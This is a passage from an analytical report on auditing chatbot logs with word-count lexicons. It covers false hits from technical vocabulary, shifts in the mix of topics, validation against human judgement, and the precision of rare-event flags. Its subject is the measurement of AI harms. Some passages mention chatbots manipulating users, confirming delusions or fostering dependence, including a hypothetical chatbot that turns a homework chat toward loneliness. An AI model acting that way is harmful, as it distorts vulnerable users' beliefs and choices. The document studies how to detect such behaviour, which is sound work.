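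Their list also has errors. It includes "critical", the word that distorted the pager study. That word accounts for 1.63 per cent of the list's hits in the section where managers discuss the company's results. Companies routinely use that section to describe their "critical accounting policies", which are not bad news.

A word can also have the expected meaning without revealing what the writer is doing. Loughran and McDonald found that company reports with more negative words preceded better earnings surprises, the opposite of what earlier researchers had found for news stories. They suggest that managers may have been trying to lower expectations. An auditor who counts words about dependence faces the same problem when a chatbot warns a user against it.

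The meanings of words also change. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the finance list's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports. The list's maintainers revise it, and the University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year they removed a word from a category. A word list for chatbot transcripts may well need more frequent revision, since a company can change how its chatbot talks overnight.

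### Technical words in chat logs

A general-purpose chatbot discusses programming, law, medicine and its users' marriages, often with the same person. A lexicon for its logs therefore has to work across many technical vocabularies. The lines in this table are invented, but each uses a term in a way that is routine in its field.

| Listed term | Why a researcher might list it | Field | Ordinary line |
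|---|---|---|---|
| depend* | The user can't manage without the chatbot | Programming | "Pin the dependency to version 4." |
| kill | Threats or despair | Programming | "Kill the process and restart the server." |
| master | Domination | Programming | "Merge the branch into master." |
| critical | Anger or blame | Programming | "There's a critical security patch." |
| recursive | Mystical talk by a chatbot about its own mind | Programming | "The recursive call never reaches its base case." |
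| trust | Appeals to the user's trust | Law | "The trust owns the house until she turns 25." |
| control | Coercion | Medicine | "The control group got a placebo." |

*Psycholinguistic Analyses in Software Engineering Text* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of this problem in programming. It reviews 43 papers that used LIWC on text about software, mostly messages between developers and posts on question-and-answer sites. Only one of those papers analysed a chatbot's answers. The review lists "bug", "kill" and "cookie" as words that LIWC may misrepresent, and notes that LIWC-22 puts "cookie" in its food category.

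Software engineering researchers have mostly taken LIWC's validity in their field on trust. In 26 of the 43 papers they did not formally evaluate its output, and in another 16 they evaluated only a larger tool or model that used it. Only nine papers raised the problem of domain vocabulary. Sajadi and colleagues found no LIWC dictionary for software engineering, although researchers in one reviewed paper had set out to build a separate lexicon of emotional arousal for the field.

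Words missing from the lexicon distort scores too. Some older versions of LIWC recognised only about 66 per cent of the words in software text, and missed terms such as "API" and "HTTP". Because LIWC divides by the total number of words, unrecognised terms lower every category score. A programmer who expressed as much anger per message as a poet would get a lower anger score if technical terms made the programmer's messages longer.

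### Text that nobody wrote for the conversation

Chat users paste in error logs, contracts, essays and other people's messages. This material can raise or lower a score. Suppose a user types 30 neutral words and pastes a 370-word log that contains "killed" 16 times. An aggression lexicon that includes "kill*" gives the message a score of 4 per cent, although the user wrote nothing aggressive. Suppose another user types 40 words, two of which express distress, and pastes 360 words of code. The code lowers the distress score from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

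A pasted document can be harder to separate from the user's own words than code because it reads like ordinary prose. A tenant who asks a chatbot to explain a lease may paste several pages about obligations, penalties and termination. If the transcript doesn't mark where the lease begins, a program will count the landlord's words as the tenant's.

The chatbot's side of a transcript can also contain text that no model generated. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two chatbots that helped 60 adults manage everyday stress over four weeks. Both ran on GPT-4.1-mini, but only one received data from a ring that recorded the user's sleep, heart rate and activity. The other usually opened with a template that repeated what the user had written and added stock phrases such as "That sounds like a lot to carry".

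The researchers used a statistical method to find the words most distinctive of each chatbot. For the chatbot without ring data, the top four were "happened", "standing", "suggests" and "carry", all of which came from its template. An auditor who read "carry" as a sign of empathy would be measuring how often the software inserted a fixed sentence. In both versions, the software also sent "I am here with you" if the model returned an empty reply, so a companionship lexicon that included this sentence would count what was in effect an error message.

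### Two chatbots with different vocabularies

The most distinctive words for the chatbot with ring data included "recovery", "elevated", "strained" and "rate". Shimgekar and colleagues note that "rate" occurred mostly in "heart rate". A researcher who had listed "rate" to detect a chatbot seeking good ratings would have found many false positives. "Recovery" would cause a similar problem in an addiction lexicon, because the chatbot was talking about physical rest.

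These differences followed from the design, because one chatbot had instructions to base its replies on physiological data. Both chatbots talked about stress, but their vocabularies would have differed even in a comparison restricted to that subject. A higher count of words about the body would not show that either chatbot was more alarming or more caring.

Shimgekar and colleagues also ran LIWC on what the participants wrote. They combined several categories, including health, body and perception, into a score called "somatic and health-related distress". It averaged 1.76 per cent among people whose chatbot had ring data and 1.45 per cent among the others. The researchers say the difference may partly echo the chatbot's language. Someone who answers a remark about their sleep will write about sleep. A broader distress score, which included words for anxiety, anger and sadness, was 3.39 per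 cent in both groups.

The difference in bodily words is also fragile. It was the only one of 26 LIWC comparisons to reach significance at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce about one. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two groups. The study is still useful here because it uses real chatbot logs and includes both sides of the conversation.

The same study shows how a search for technical names can also match ordinary words. The researchers searched the chatbots' messages for named coping exercises and found "grounding" in 60.7 per cent of sessions with ring data and 54.9 per cent of the others. They warn that some matches may be ordinary uses of the word. One exercise is called STOP, and because the search ignored capitalisation, as described it would also match a stock closing message that invited users to "stop the conversation".

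### When only the mix of subjects changes

Word counts can change over time even if the chatbot behaves as before. A lexicon might match 0.2 per cent of the words in coding chats and 1.0 per cent in relationship chats, whatever the chatbot does. If coding chats supply 80 per cent of all words in January and relationship chats supply the rest, the average hit rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36 per cent.

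In February the chatbot becomes popular with people who want dating advice, and the mix moves to 60/40. The average is now 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.52 per cent, a rise of 44 per cent with no change in behaviour. An auditor who saw only the average might well blame a model update that happened to come out at the same time.

A shift in the mix of topics can even hide an improvement. Suppose the February update had made the chatbot less clingy and lowered the rate in relationship chats to 0.8 per cent. The overall average would still rise, to 0.44 per cent. The auditor can check for this by recalculating the February average with January's mix.

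| Month | Coding/relationship mix | Rate in coding chats | Rate in relationship chats | Average | Average with January's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80/20 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| February, same behaviour | 60/40 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.52% | 0.36% |
| February, less clingy | 60/40 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.44% | 0.32% |

The subject can also distort word counts within one conversation. If a user begins by talking about a broken spreadsheet and ends by talking about a divorce, both speakers' vocabulary will probably change.

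### Remedies and their limits

Removing repeated text would have prevented the largest error in the pager study. Pury recommends treating each message as a separate unit, reading samples of every keyword in context and looking for repeated false hits. The reboot messages contained different machine names and times, so a search for exact duplicates would not have been enough, but a program can replace names and numbers with placeholders before comparing messages.

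Some repeated text is meaningful, however. One of the most frequent pager messages on September 11 was "Call me", and deleting the repeats would have removed much of the evidence that people wanted to reach one another. In chat logs, the repeated text may be the behaviour an auditor is looking for. If a company scripted a manipulative reply to every goodbye, deleting repeats would remove nearly every copy of that reply. It is safer to count repeated passages separately and read one copy of each than to delete them.

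Removing boilerplate also matters more in some collections than in others. Loughran and McDonald left out the exhibits attached to annual reports because these contain standard wording, such as a certificate signed by the chief executive that includes "untrue" and "fraud". But their main conclusions were the same when they included the exhibits, probably because most companies attached similar text. The reboot messages, in contrast, became a larger share of the total as the day went on.

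Comparing conversations on the same subject controls for changes in the mix of subjects, as in the last column of the table above. This requires a subject label for every conversation, and conversations under a broad label can still vary widely. "Programming" covers both a student writing a first loop and a developer dealing with a failed server and an angry boss at 3 a.m. Narrower labels leave fewer conversations to compare under each label, and many conversations cover more than one subject.

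Another option is to compare a text with earlier texts from the same source, to cancel out habitual vocabulary. Loughran and McDonald tried this in finance, using scores based on changes from a past benchmark, and found no reduction in noise. They suggest that random variation in common words may cause much of the change. A new job or project could also give a chat user a whole new vocabulary.

Domain-specific lists work best where the text stays within one domain. Annual reports suit them because companies write these reports for a similar purpose every year. A general-purpose chatbot would need many lists and a reliable way to choose between them, perhaps several times in one conversation.

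The weighting scheme from finance needs fewer resources, but it may fail on chat logs. Part of a word's weight is the logarithm of N/d, where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A word such as "costs" that appears in 90 per cent of company reports gets a factor of about 0.1 and loses most of its influence. But technical words are rare in a mixed collection of chats. If "dependency" appears in 2 per cent of the chats and "alone" in 10 per cent, their factors are 3.9 and 2.3, so the scheme would give the programming term more weight than the word that might express loneliness.

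Matched controls come closest to isolating the chatbot's behaviour. An auditor could send the same user messages, instructions and pasted files to two versions of a chatbot and compare the replies. For long coding sessions, a control might use neutral filler text of the same length. The match must be close, because the two chatbots in the stress study had different vocabularies even though they shared a model, an interface and a set of exercises. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest giving the control participants rings too in future work. Matched controls suit experiments better than existing logs, where no two users have the same conversation.

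### When the subject is part of the harm

Controlling for subject can also remove a real difference. People are more vulnerable when they discuss loneliness or a failing marriage than when they fix a spreadsheet, and measured rates of harm do vary by subject. Suppose a chatbot manipulates users in 0.1 per cent of coding chats and 2 per cent of relationship chats. If 80 per cent of chats are about coding and 20 per cent are about relationships, 0.48 per cent of all chats contain manipulation. If the split changes to 60/40, the rate rises to 0.86 per cent. Controlling for subject would remove this 79 per cent increase.

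An auditor who held the mix of conversations constant would report no change. That would correctly describe how the chatbot responds to each kind of conversation, but it would be badly misleading about how many people the chatbot manipulates. A company needs the adjusted figure to decide whether an update caused a problem, and the unadjusted figure to decide how many staff should review conversations.

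Adjusting word counts for subject is harder to defend when the chatbot helps to choose the subject. Imagine that a student asks about homework and the chatbot replies by asking whether they feel lonely. If they then talk about loneliness for an hour, a classifier will label most of the conversation as emotional support. The word counts may be normal compared with other support conversations, even though the chatbot changed the subject. An auditor would have to look at who raised the new subject and how the user responded.

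## How closely do dictionary scores match human judgement?

Controlling for the subject of a conversation removes one source of error, but it doesn't show that the remaining score measures what its name suggests. Researchers test this by comparing lexicon scores with human judgement in three ways that are easy to confuse: they check whether words are categorised correctly, how a message sounds to readers, or what the writer feels. In the invented message "My sister was furious with me, but honestly it was quite funny," a lexicon that counts "furious" as an anger word has categorised it correctly. A reader would probably say the message doesn't sound very angry, and the writer may in fact be hurt and hiding it. A lexicon can therefore categorise every word correctly and still disagree with readers, who may all agree with one another but misjudge the writer.

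Researchers have compared dictionary scores with human judgement on forum posts, Facebook updates, news and recorded speech. None of this material comes from chatbot logs, so the results apply to chat transcripts only by analogy.

### Words in the right category

Security researchers often run LIWC on extremist writing, and Hunter and Grant tested its reliability on such writing. Because checking LIWC-22's decisions by hand is slow, they took only 2,771 words from a 417-million-word collection of posts on a white nationalist forum. The words came from eight users, with between 266 and 405 words from each. The researchers examined 15 categories, of which eight were frequent in every user's posts and seven are common in studies of extremism. They corrected the spelling first, as LIWC's manual advises, so the text was cleaner than most chat logs.

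For each category, they counted the correct hits, the false hits and the words LIWC missed. These are their results for nine of the categories.

| Category | Words LIWC counted | Precision | Words LIWC missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | 280 | 49.6% | 1 | 99.3% |
| Prepositions | 352 | 80.7% | 0 | 100% |
| "They", "them" and related forms | 87 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Cognition | 406 | 98.5% | 52 | 88.5% |
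| Social | 400 | 100% | 163 | 70.9% |
| Emotion | 55 | 98.2% | 38 | 58.7% |
| Negative emotion | 32 | 96.9% | 22 | 58.5% |
| Power | 66 | 95.3% | 73 | 45.5% |
| Anger | 10 | 100% | 14 | 41.7% |

Most errors in the grammatical categories were false hits. LIWC does not analyse grammar, so it counted "having" in "having a rebellious attitude" as an auxiliary verb, although it is the main verb there. All but one of the 141 false auxiliary verbs were of this kind. It also counted the "to" in "able to use" as a preposition.

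In the psychological categories, by contrast, almost every word LIWC counted belonged there, but it missed many others, usually because they weren't in the relevant part of the dictionary. "Loser" counts towards power but "lost" does not, and "regret" counts towards affect (a broad category of feelings and judgements) but "sorry" does not. A few misses had technical causes. LIWC-22 treats "you mean" as a single phrase about thinking, so it seems not to count the "you" as a social word. In the affect category, one misspelled dictionary entry for a racial slur caused 20 misses, which Hunter and Grant left out of their recall figure.

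The researchers served as the judges themselves. They discussed doubtful cases and turned their decisions into rules, but they report no kappa or other measure of agreement. This omission matters most for recall, because counting a miss means deciding that an unlisted word belongs in the dictionary. For example, they treat "help" as a missing power word, and another team might well disagree. They think they are more likely to have undercounted misses than overcounted them. The published counts also have gaps. In the affect category, 22 of the 188 counted words appear as neither right nor wrong, though precision would still be 85 per cent even if all of them were errors.

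The small sample is a more serious limitation. LIWC found 10 of the 24 anger words, a recall with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 61 per cent. The interval for its precision of 10 out of 10 is 69 to 100 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater, because the words came from only eight people and are not independent. Hunter and Grant defend the sample by arguing that a few counterexamples are enough to show that a tool is flawed. This argument can fairly refute a claim that LIWC is reliable everywhere, but the sample gives only a rough idea of how often LIWC goes wrong in other texts.

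Their criticism of the summary variables is also only partly convincing. They argue that errors in counting prepositions and auxiliary verbs cast doubt on Analytical Thinking, which draws on both categories. But if the original researchers' data had the same miscounts of "have" and "to" when they linked this score to people's thinking, the errors were part of the measure they tested. The errors would be a problem if they occurred at a different rate in a new kind of text.

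### Ten correct anger words

Word-level precision measures how often the words LIWC counts as anger words belong in that category. Even if LIWC's precision for anger really were 100 per cent, this would not show that anyone on the forum was angry. There were only ten anger words among eight people, and a user might have written "furious" about an opponent or "hate" about a feeling they once had. Both would count as correct matches, because precision takes no account of whose anger a word refers to. It also takes no account of how much anger a writer expresses without using any listed word.

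Researchers have used "they" and "them" as a sign of "othering", or treating people as an alien group. LIWC counted these pronouns without error. They made up between 1 and 5 per cent of each user's words, but direct references to out-groups made up a further 2.6 to 7.3 per cent. LIWC's dictionary lacked some of those terms and listed others under different headings. A researcher who relied on the pronoun score would therefore have missed much of the othering.

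Checking hits against a category also assumes that the category fits the concept being measured. *A multi-method phenotypic study of sex differences in pragmatic language in autism* found "dork", "hazy" and "welcome" in LIWC-22's affect list. It concluded that the list did not fit the concept it set out to measure and created its own dictionaries instead.

### Words that express emotion in context

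A stricter test is whether a counted word expresses emotion in its sentence. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, took 1,000 Facebook updates that each contained a word from LIWC's positive or negative emotion list. Three judges decided whether the sentence would convey less of that emotion without the word. By majority vote, 70.4 per cent of the hits were correct.

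The judges found many of these decisions hard. All three agreed on 74.4 per cent of the updates, compared with 34.3 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa-style agreement of about 0.61. The judges were also lenient, since they accepted "Happy New Year" as an expression of positive emotion. One annotator then examined the causes of 100 errors. The most common was a word used in another sense (38 cases), followed by negation (16) and the wrong part of speech (15). Word stems caused a few more errors, such as "numb*" matching "number".

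In 2009, Bantum and Owen published a much larger check, using 165,754 words written by 63 women with breast cancer in an internet support group. Two trained coders marked the words that expressed emotion in context and tried to separate emotional from physical pain. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80, and two further raters who reviewed a third of the text reached 0.69. According to Schwartz and colleagues, LIWC identified 88 per cent of the emotional words, but only 31 per cent of the words it flagged were correct.

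Bantum (2020), in *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors*, tested three editions of LIWC against the same human codes. The coders had found emotion in 1.8 per cent of the words. LIWC 2001 counted 4.8 per cent as emotional, with a recall of 85.8 per cent and a precision of 32.6 per cent. LIWC 2015 counted 6.1 per cent, with a recall of 90.4 per cent and a precision of 27.0 per cent. The larger 2015 dictionary found a few more of the emotional words but produced many more false hits, even though it no longer counted every "like" as a positive emotion. The highest precision for any emotion was 64 per cent, for anxiety in the 2001 edition.

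The coders' rules may have inflated the number of false hits. They had to mark the word that "most acutely captured the emotion" in a sentence. Taken literally, that would mean marking only one of the two emotional words in "I was scared and miserable", and LIWC's hit on the other would count as false. The coders also sorted words into the categories of LIWC 2001, which may have favoured that edition. Still, sentences with two emotional words would have to be very common to explain why almost three quarters of the hits were wrong.

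These studies give very different figures for the precision of LIWC's emotion words.

| Study | What the judges decided about each counted word | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Grant | Does it belong in the emotion category? | 98.2% |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Would the sentence convey less emotion without it? | 70.4% |
| Bantum, LIWC 2015 | Does it express emotion in its context? | 27.0% |

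The texts and editions differ too, but much of the gap probably comes from the questions the judges were asked. In "The doctor was happy with my scan," "happy" is an emotion word, and the sentence would be less positive without it, but a strict coder might say that the patient has expressed no emotion of her own. Anyone who cites a precision of 98 per cent for LIWC should therefore say what the judges were judging. The cancer study's question is the most relevant to detecting a user's distress in a chat log.

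### Scores compared with readers' ratings

A program's scores can correlate strongly with human judgement even when many of its hits are wrong. Suppose that readers find one, two and three emotional words in three texts of the same length, and a program counts three, six and nine. Two thirds of the hits are wrong, but the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1. The program ranks the texts correctly, and its scores would mislead only someone who treated them as true counts or applied a fixed threshold to them.

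The original validations of LIWC's 2001, 2007 and 2015 editions correlated its scores with judges' ratings. Bantum objects that a correlation shows how closely two measures vary together, not how accurate either is. This is correct, but whether it matters depends on the use. Correlation is the right statistic for ranking long texts, but it is a poor way for an auditor to check whether a particular flag is right.

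A custom lexicon can agree fairly well with readers. *The Assessment of Body Image Based on Large Language Model* (2025) describes a lexicon for posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Five raters scored 500 posts from 1 to 5 on four aspects of body image. Correlations between word frequencies and ratings ranged from 0.52 for perceptions of the body to 0.63 for negative attitudes towards it, so the lexicon accounted for 27 to 39 per cent of the variation in ratings. Part of the remaining variation came from the raters' inconsistency. In a trial on 30 posts, their agreement was 0.63 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

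The researchers chose four fifths of the 500 posts by keyword, which probably made the lexicon look more accurate than it is. In a random sample, far fewer posts would have mentioned bodies, and the lexicon would have had to pick them out from posts on other subjects. A sample chosen by keyword also contains few posts that discuss the subject in unexpected words. An auditor who tests a manipulation lexicon mainly on conversations it has already flagged will make the same mistake.

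News is harder for general lexicons. *Easy Doesn't Do It* compared five ready-made tools for measuring the tone of economic news, and two tailor-made ones, with human coding. The ready-made tools agreed little with one another, so a researcher's choice of tool could change the result. They matched the human coders no better on headlines than on full articles, even though a headline makes a single point. Combining several dictionaries worked comparably well.

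*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) made a direct comparison between people and programs, using Dutch headlines about the economy. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, machine learning came next, and none of the dictionaries reached an acceptable standard. (Machine learning does not always win. Bantum's team had earlier built a program to find emotion in text and found that it was not necessarily more predictive than LIWC.)

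*The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning* argues that lexicons work across many subjects and give graded scores, though they may lose some accuracy. It averages the scores from several general lexicons and reports strong performance on texts from a range of fields. Averaging helps when only some of the lexicons misread a word, but not when they all do. Lists of positive and negative words are also of limited use for detecting manipulation, because a manipulative message can be positive or negative.

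### Scores compared with the writer's feelings

Readers can judge only what a text conveys, so researchers need to ask the writer or find other evidence to learn whether a score reflects the writer's state.

In *Measuring Emotional Expression with the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count*, Kahn, Tobin and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments in which people wrote about sad or amusing memories, or described their reactions to film clips. LIWC's emotion counts differed between the sad and the amusing texts as expected, and the researchers concluded that LIWC is a valid measure of how people express emotion in words. However, the counts were only weakly related to differences between individuals, such as how strongly each person tends to react.

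The third experiment shows why both findings can be true. Sixty-six people talked about their feelings after watching a comedy and a film of a funeral. LIWC scores distinguished responses to the two films, but counts of negative words after the funeral film had no significant correlation with how sad people said they were. Counts of positive words after the comedy did correlate with amusement.

Dictionary scores mostly match human judgement poorly in everyday writing. *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into…* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared young adults' Facebook posts with how they said they felt throughout the day. Across four studies, the use of emotion words neither predicted people's reported feelings nor followed from them. Judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were did predict how people felt, so the posts contained information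 about feelings that the word counts missed.

Kross and colleagues also simulated larger datasets. The relationship between emotion words and feelings became statistically significant as the number of observations grew, but it ran opposite to the expected direction in three of six models. A company with millions of chats could easily get such a significant result and think it had validated its lexicon.

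Sun and colleagues (2020), in *The Language of Well-Being*, found much the same in speech. Students wore a device that recorded 30 seconds of sound every nine and a half minutes, and reported their emotions four times a day. The researchers matched 1,579 of these reports, from 185 students, with what each student said in the surrounding three hours. They tested whether a student used more emotion words than usual when feeling better or worse than usual.

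The standardised coefficients, which work roughly like correlations here, were 0.00 for positive words and positive emotion, and 0.01 for negative words and negative emotion. The confidence intervals ran from −0.06 to 0.05 and from −0.05 to 0.07, so the study ruled out all but a very weak relationship. Research assistants who listened to the recordings did better, with coefficients of 0.37 for positive and 0.16 for negative emotion. They could hear laughter and tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. But even the total number of words a student spoke predicted positive emotion better (0.20) than the number of positive words did.

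The transcripts for each report averaged only 177 words, which might explain the poor result. But the researchers also compared averages over the whole recording period for 248 students, with about 2,500 words from each, and again found no significant relationship between the emotion categories and self-reported emotion. This finding does not support the argument by LIWC's developers that errors cancel out over a longer text.

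### The evidence in LIWC's favour

Dictionaries do much better when people describe events that differ sharply in emotion. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion* (Munin, Ong and colleagues, 2025) tested LIWC-22 and four other dictionaries on three large datasets. In one, 49 people told stories about the best and worst events of their lives and then rated how they had felt while telling them. Across 193 stories, the dictionaries' measures of positive and negative language correlated with these self-ratings at 0.51 to 0.64. The scores also correlated with the ratings of observers who watched videos of the storytelling.

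In another dataset, 602 people wrote about a time they had rejected someone, such as by turning down a date. Five of six dictionary measures still correlated significantly with the emotions the writers remembered, but only at 0.07 to 0.20. Unlike the previous dataset, this one contained only stories about an unpleasant subject. Counting words can fairly easily separate a story about a wedding from one about a funeral, but it is much harder to rank stories that are all about rejection this way.

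The third dataset, which is the closest to chat, consists of transcripts of video calls in which pairs of strangers got to know each other. The calls lasted about half an hour, and the transcripts averaged more than 2,500 words. Dictionary scores for these transcripts showed no consistent relationship with how people said they felt. Munin and colleagues conclude that researchers may use language to study emotion when other measures are impractical, but their data on stories support this better than their data on conversations.

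Pronoun counts have also produced a favourable result. In 2017 Edwards and Holtzman combined 21 studies covering 3,758 people in total and found that those with more symptoms of depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. The finding has held up across many samples, and it supports the developers' view that a word can be informative even if its meaning is unrelated to what is being measured. But the correlation was 0.13, so pronoun use accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in depression.

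Negative emotion words are probably weakly related to depression too. Sun and colleagues list earlier studies with conflicting results, but the results largely track sample size. A meta-analysis of more than 4,300 people found the relationship, as did three single studies with between 201 and 483 participants. The three studies that found no relationship had between 22 and 96 participants. A real effect that is too weak for small studies to detect would produce this pattern.

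*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports similarly weak correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for Facebook and Twitter users. The last column of the table below converts such correlations into the chance that someone with an above-average score is also above average on what the score should reflect, assuming that both follow a bell curve. A useless score would give 50 per cent.

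| Comparison | Correlation | Chance of being above average |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words and feelings in everyday speech (Sun and colleagues) | 0.00 to 0.01 | 50% |
| "I" words and depression (Edwards and Holtzman) | 0.13 | 54% |
| Emotion words and feelings on social media (*Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media*) | 0.1 to 0.2 | 53–57% |
| Tone and remembered emotion in stories of rejection (Munin and colleagues) | 0.07 to 0.20 | 52–57% |
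| Tone and self-rated emotion in stories of best and worst events (Munin and colleagues) | 0.51 to 0.64 | 68–73% |

### Groups, long texts and single messages

The evidence supports using dictionary scores to compare groups more than to judge individuals. A correlation of 0.13 is nearly useless for deciding whether one person is depressed, but a researcher comparing equal groups of depressed and non-depressed people would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with about 230 people in each. The groups must talk about similar things, as the pager messages and company reports show. The researcher would also need evidence that the score correlates with depression in that kind of text, since the Facebook simulations produced significant results in the wrong direction.

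A dictionary can give a reasonable idea of whether a story several hundred words long is happy or sad, but the video calls and the student recordings suggest that it does badly on ordinary conversation, even with thousands of words from each person. A long chat about a spreadsheet is probably more like those conversations than like a story about the worst day of someone's life.

None of these studies justifies drawing a conclusion about a person from one short message. The best argument for doing so is the high recall in the cancer study. Bantum points out that identifying too many cases may be acceptable where missing one could be grave, as with suicide risk. A lexicon used this way selects messages for someone to read, and most of its selections will be wrong. Hunter and Grant similarly allow that LIWC could serve as a "signposting tool" if people check what it finds.

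All of this evidence concerns emotion, depression, body image or the tone of news, so none of it validates a word list for manipulation by chatbots. A good result for sadness would not carry over to manipulation, because manipulators seldom name their tactics the way people often name their sadness. An auditor should treat a manipulation lexicon as untested until someone has compared its flags with human readings of real transcripts, including ones it did not flag.

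Researchers also have a less clear standard for checking manipulation scores than for checking dependence scores. For dependence, they can ask users about their lives or look at how their use has changed. For manipulation, asking the chatbot how it felt cannot settle whether it manipulated someone. The remaining options are readers' judgements, on which people may not agree, and measurable effects on users, such as the extra messages that people in the farewell study sent after saying goodbye.

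## What is a flag worth when the behaviour is rare?

When manipulation is rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if it usually agrees with human readers. If one conversation in a thousand shows manipulation, the detector has 999 chances to raise a false flag for every chance to raise a correct one. To judge how far to trust a flag, an auditor therefore needs the base rate as well as the detector's error rates.

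### Base rates from real conversations

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with manipulation but does not require any intent. It has three forms:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot might give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
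- Value judgement distortion potential: the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot.
- Action distortion potential: the user lets the chatbot make or script personal decisions.

The researchers also measured four conditions that might make these risks worse: attachment, dependence, vulnerability and a tendency to treat the chatbot as an authority. All seven scales ran from none through mild and moderate to severe. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those.

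Reality distortion potential was the most common of the three forms at the severe level, found in 0.076 per cent of all conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Opus found moderate or severe potential of some form in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up some 40 per cent of the traffic.

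Evidence of actual harm was rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

They also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a changing mix of subjects cannot explain the whole increase. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a company can't rely on complaints to find them.

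The base rate also depends on whether the auditor counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The message rate applies to a detector that flags messages, and the user rate to one that flags users.

### From base rate to precision

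Suppose the true rate of severe reality distortion potential is 0.076 per cent, and a detector has 90 per cent recall and 99 per cent specificity, which would be very good for most of the detectors discussed so far. In 100,000 conversations, it would produce these results.

| | Shows the behaviour | Does not show it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 68 | 999 | 1,067 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 98,925 | 98,933 |
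| Total | 76 | 99,924 | 100,000 |

Only 68 of the 1,067 flags are correct, a precision of 6.4 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a table:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The term 1 − specificity is the false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags. Here the formula gives (0.9 × 0.00076) / (0.9 × 0.00076 + 0.01 × 0.99924) = 0.064.

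Better recall would hardly improve precision, which would still be only 7.1 per cent if the detector caught all 76 cases. To reach 50 per cent precision at the original recall, the detector could raise no more than 68 false flags in 99,924 harmless conversations, a specificity of about 99.93 per cent.

The flag is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that a conversation shows the behaviour by 90, which is the likelihood ratio (recall divided by the false positive rate). Because the behaviour is so rare, the odds after a flag are still only about 1 to 15, up from about 1 to 1,315.

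Medical researchers know this problem well. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a meta-analysis, applied a likelihood ratio of 10 to populations with low, medium and high rates of suicidal behaviour. Precision was 0.10 per cent in the low-rate population, 17 per cent in the medium-rate population and 66 per cent in the high-rate population.

The next table applies the invented detector (90 per cent recall, 99 per cent specificity) to several of the rates from Claude conversations.

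| What the detector looks for | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential, all subjects | 0.076% | 6.4% |
| Severe vulnerability, all subjects | 0.33% | 23% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software | Under 1% | Under 48% |
| Moderate or severe potential, health | 5% | 83% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships | 8% | 89% |

A lexicon's specificity is unlikely to stay at 99 per cent on relationship chats, because many of the listed words are common in any discussion of relationships. If specificity fell to 90 per cent, precision in these chats would fall from 89 to 44 per cent. Software chats have a low base rate and also produce false hits, from words such as "kill" and "dependency". At a base rate of 1 per cent, a specificity of 90 per cent would give a precision of about 8 per cent.

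An auditor can often find an upper limit on precision without reading any conversations. A detector cannot make more correct flags than there are true cases, so its precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the share of conversations it flags. If a manipulation lexicon flags 5 per cent of conversations, and the highest credible estimate of the base rate is 0.1 per cent, at least 98 per cent of its flags are false.

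### Fifty conversations and one labeller

The figure of 0.076 per cent is itself a flag rate, representing about 1,140 conversations that Opus rated as severe. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifier against human judgement, but that test cannot show how many of these ratings are wrong, as some presumably are.

The sample was 50 English-language conversations that users had rated, deliberately including a large share that an initial classifier had labelled severe. One person rated each conversation on the seven scales, producing 350 ratings. Opus matched these ratings exactly in 74.29 per cent of cases and came within one step in 96.29 per cent.

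The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts Opus as agreeing if it called a conversation severe and the person called it moderate, which is a false flag for anyone counting severe cases. Both figures also pool all seven scales and all four levels of severity, whereas precision concerns only the conversations that Opus rated as severe on a particular scale.

Oversampling severe cases was sensible, since a random sample of 50 would probably have contained none. But it makes precision look far better than it would be in ordinary traffic. If 25 of the 50 conversations were truly severe, and a classifier found all of them but wrongly flagged one of the other 25, its precision in the sample would be 96 per cent. At the same error rates, 100,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 4,000 false flags and 76 correct ones, so precision would be under 2 per cent.

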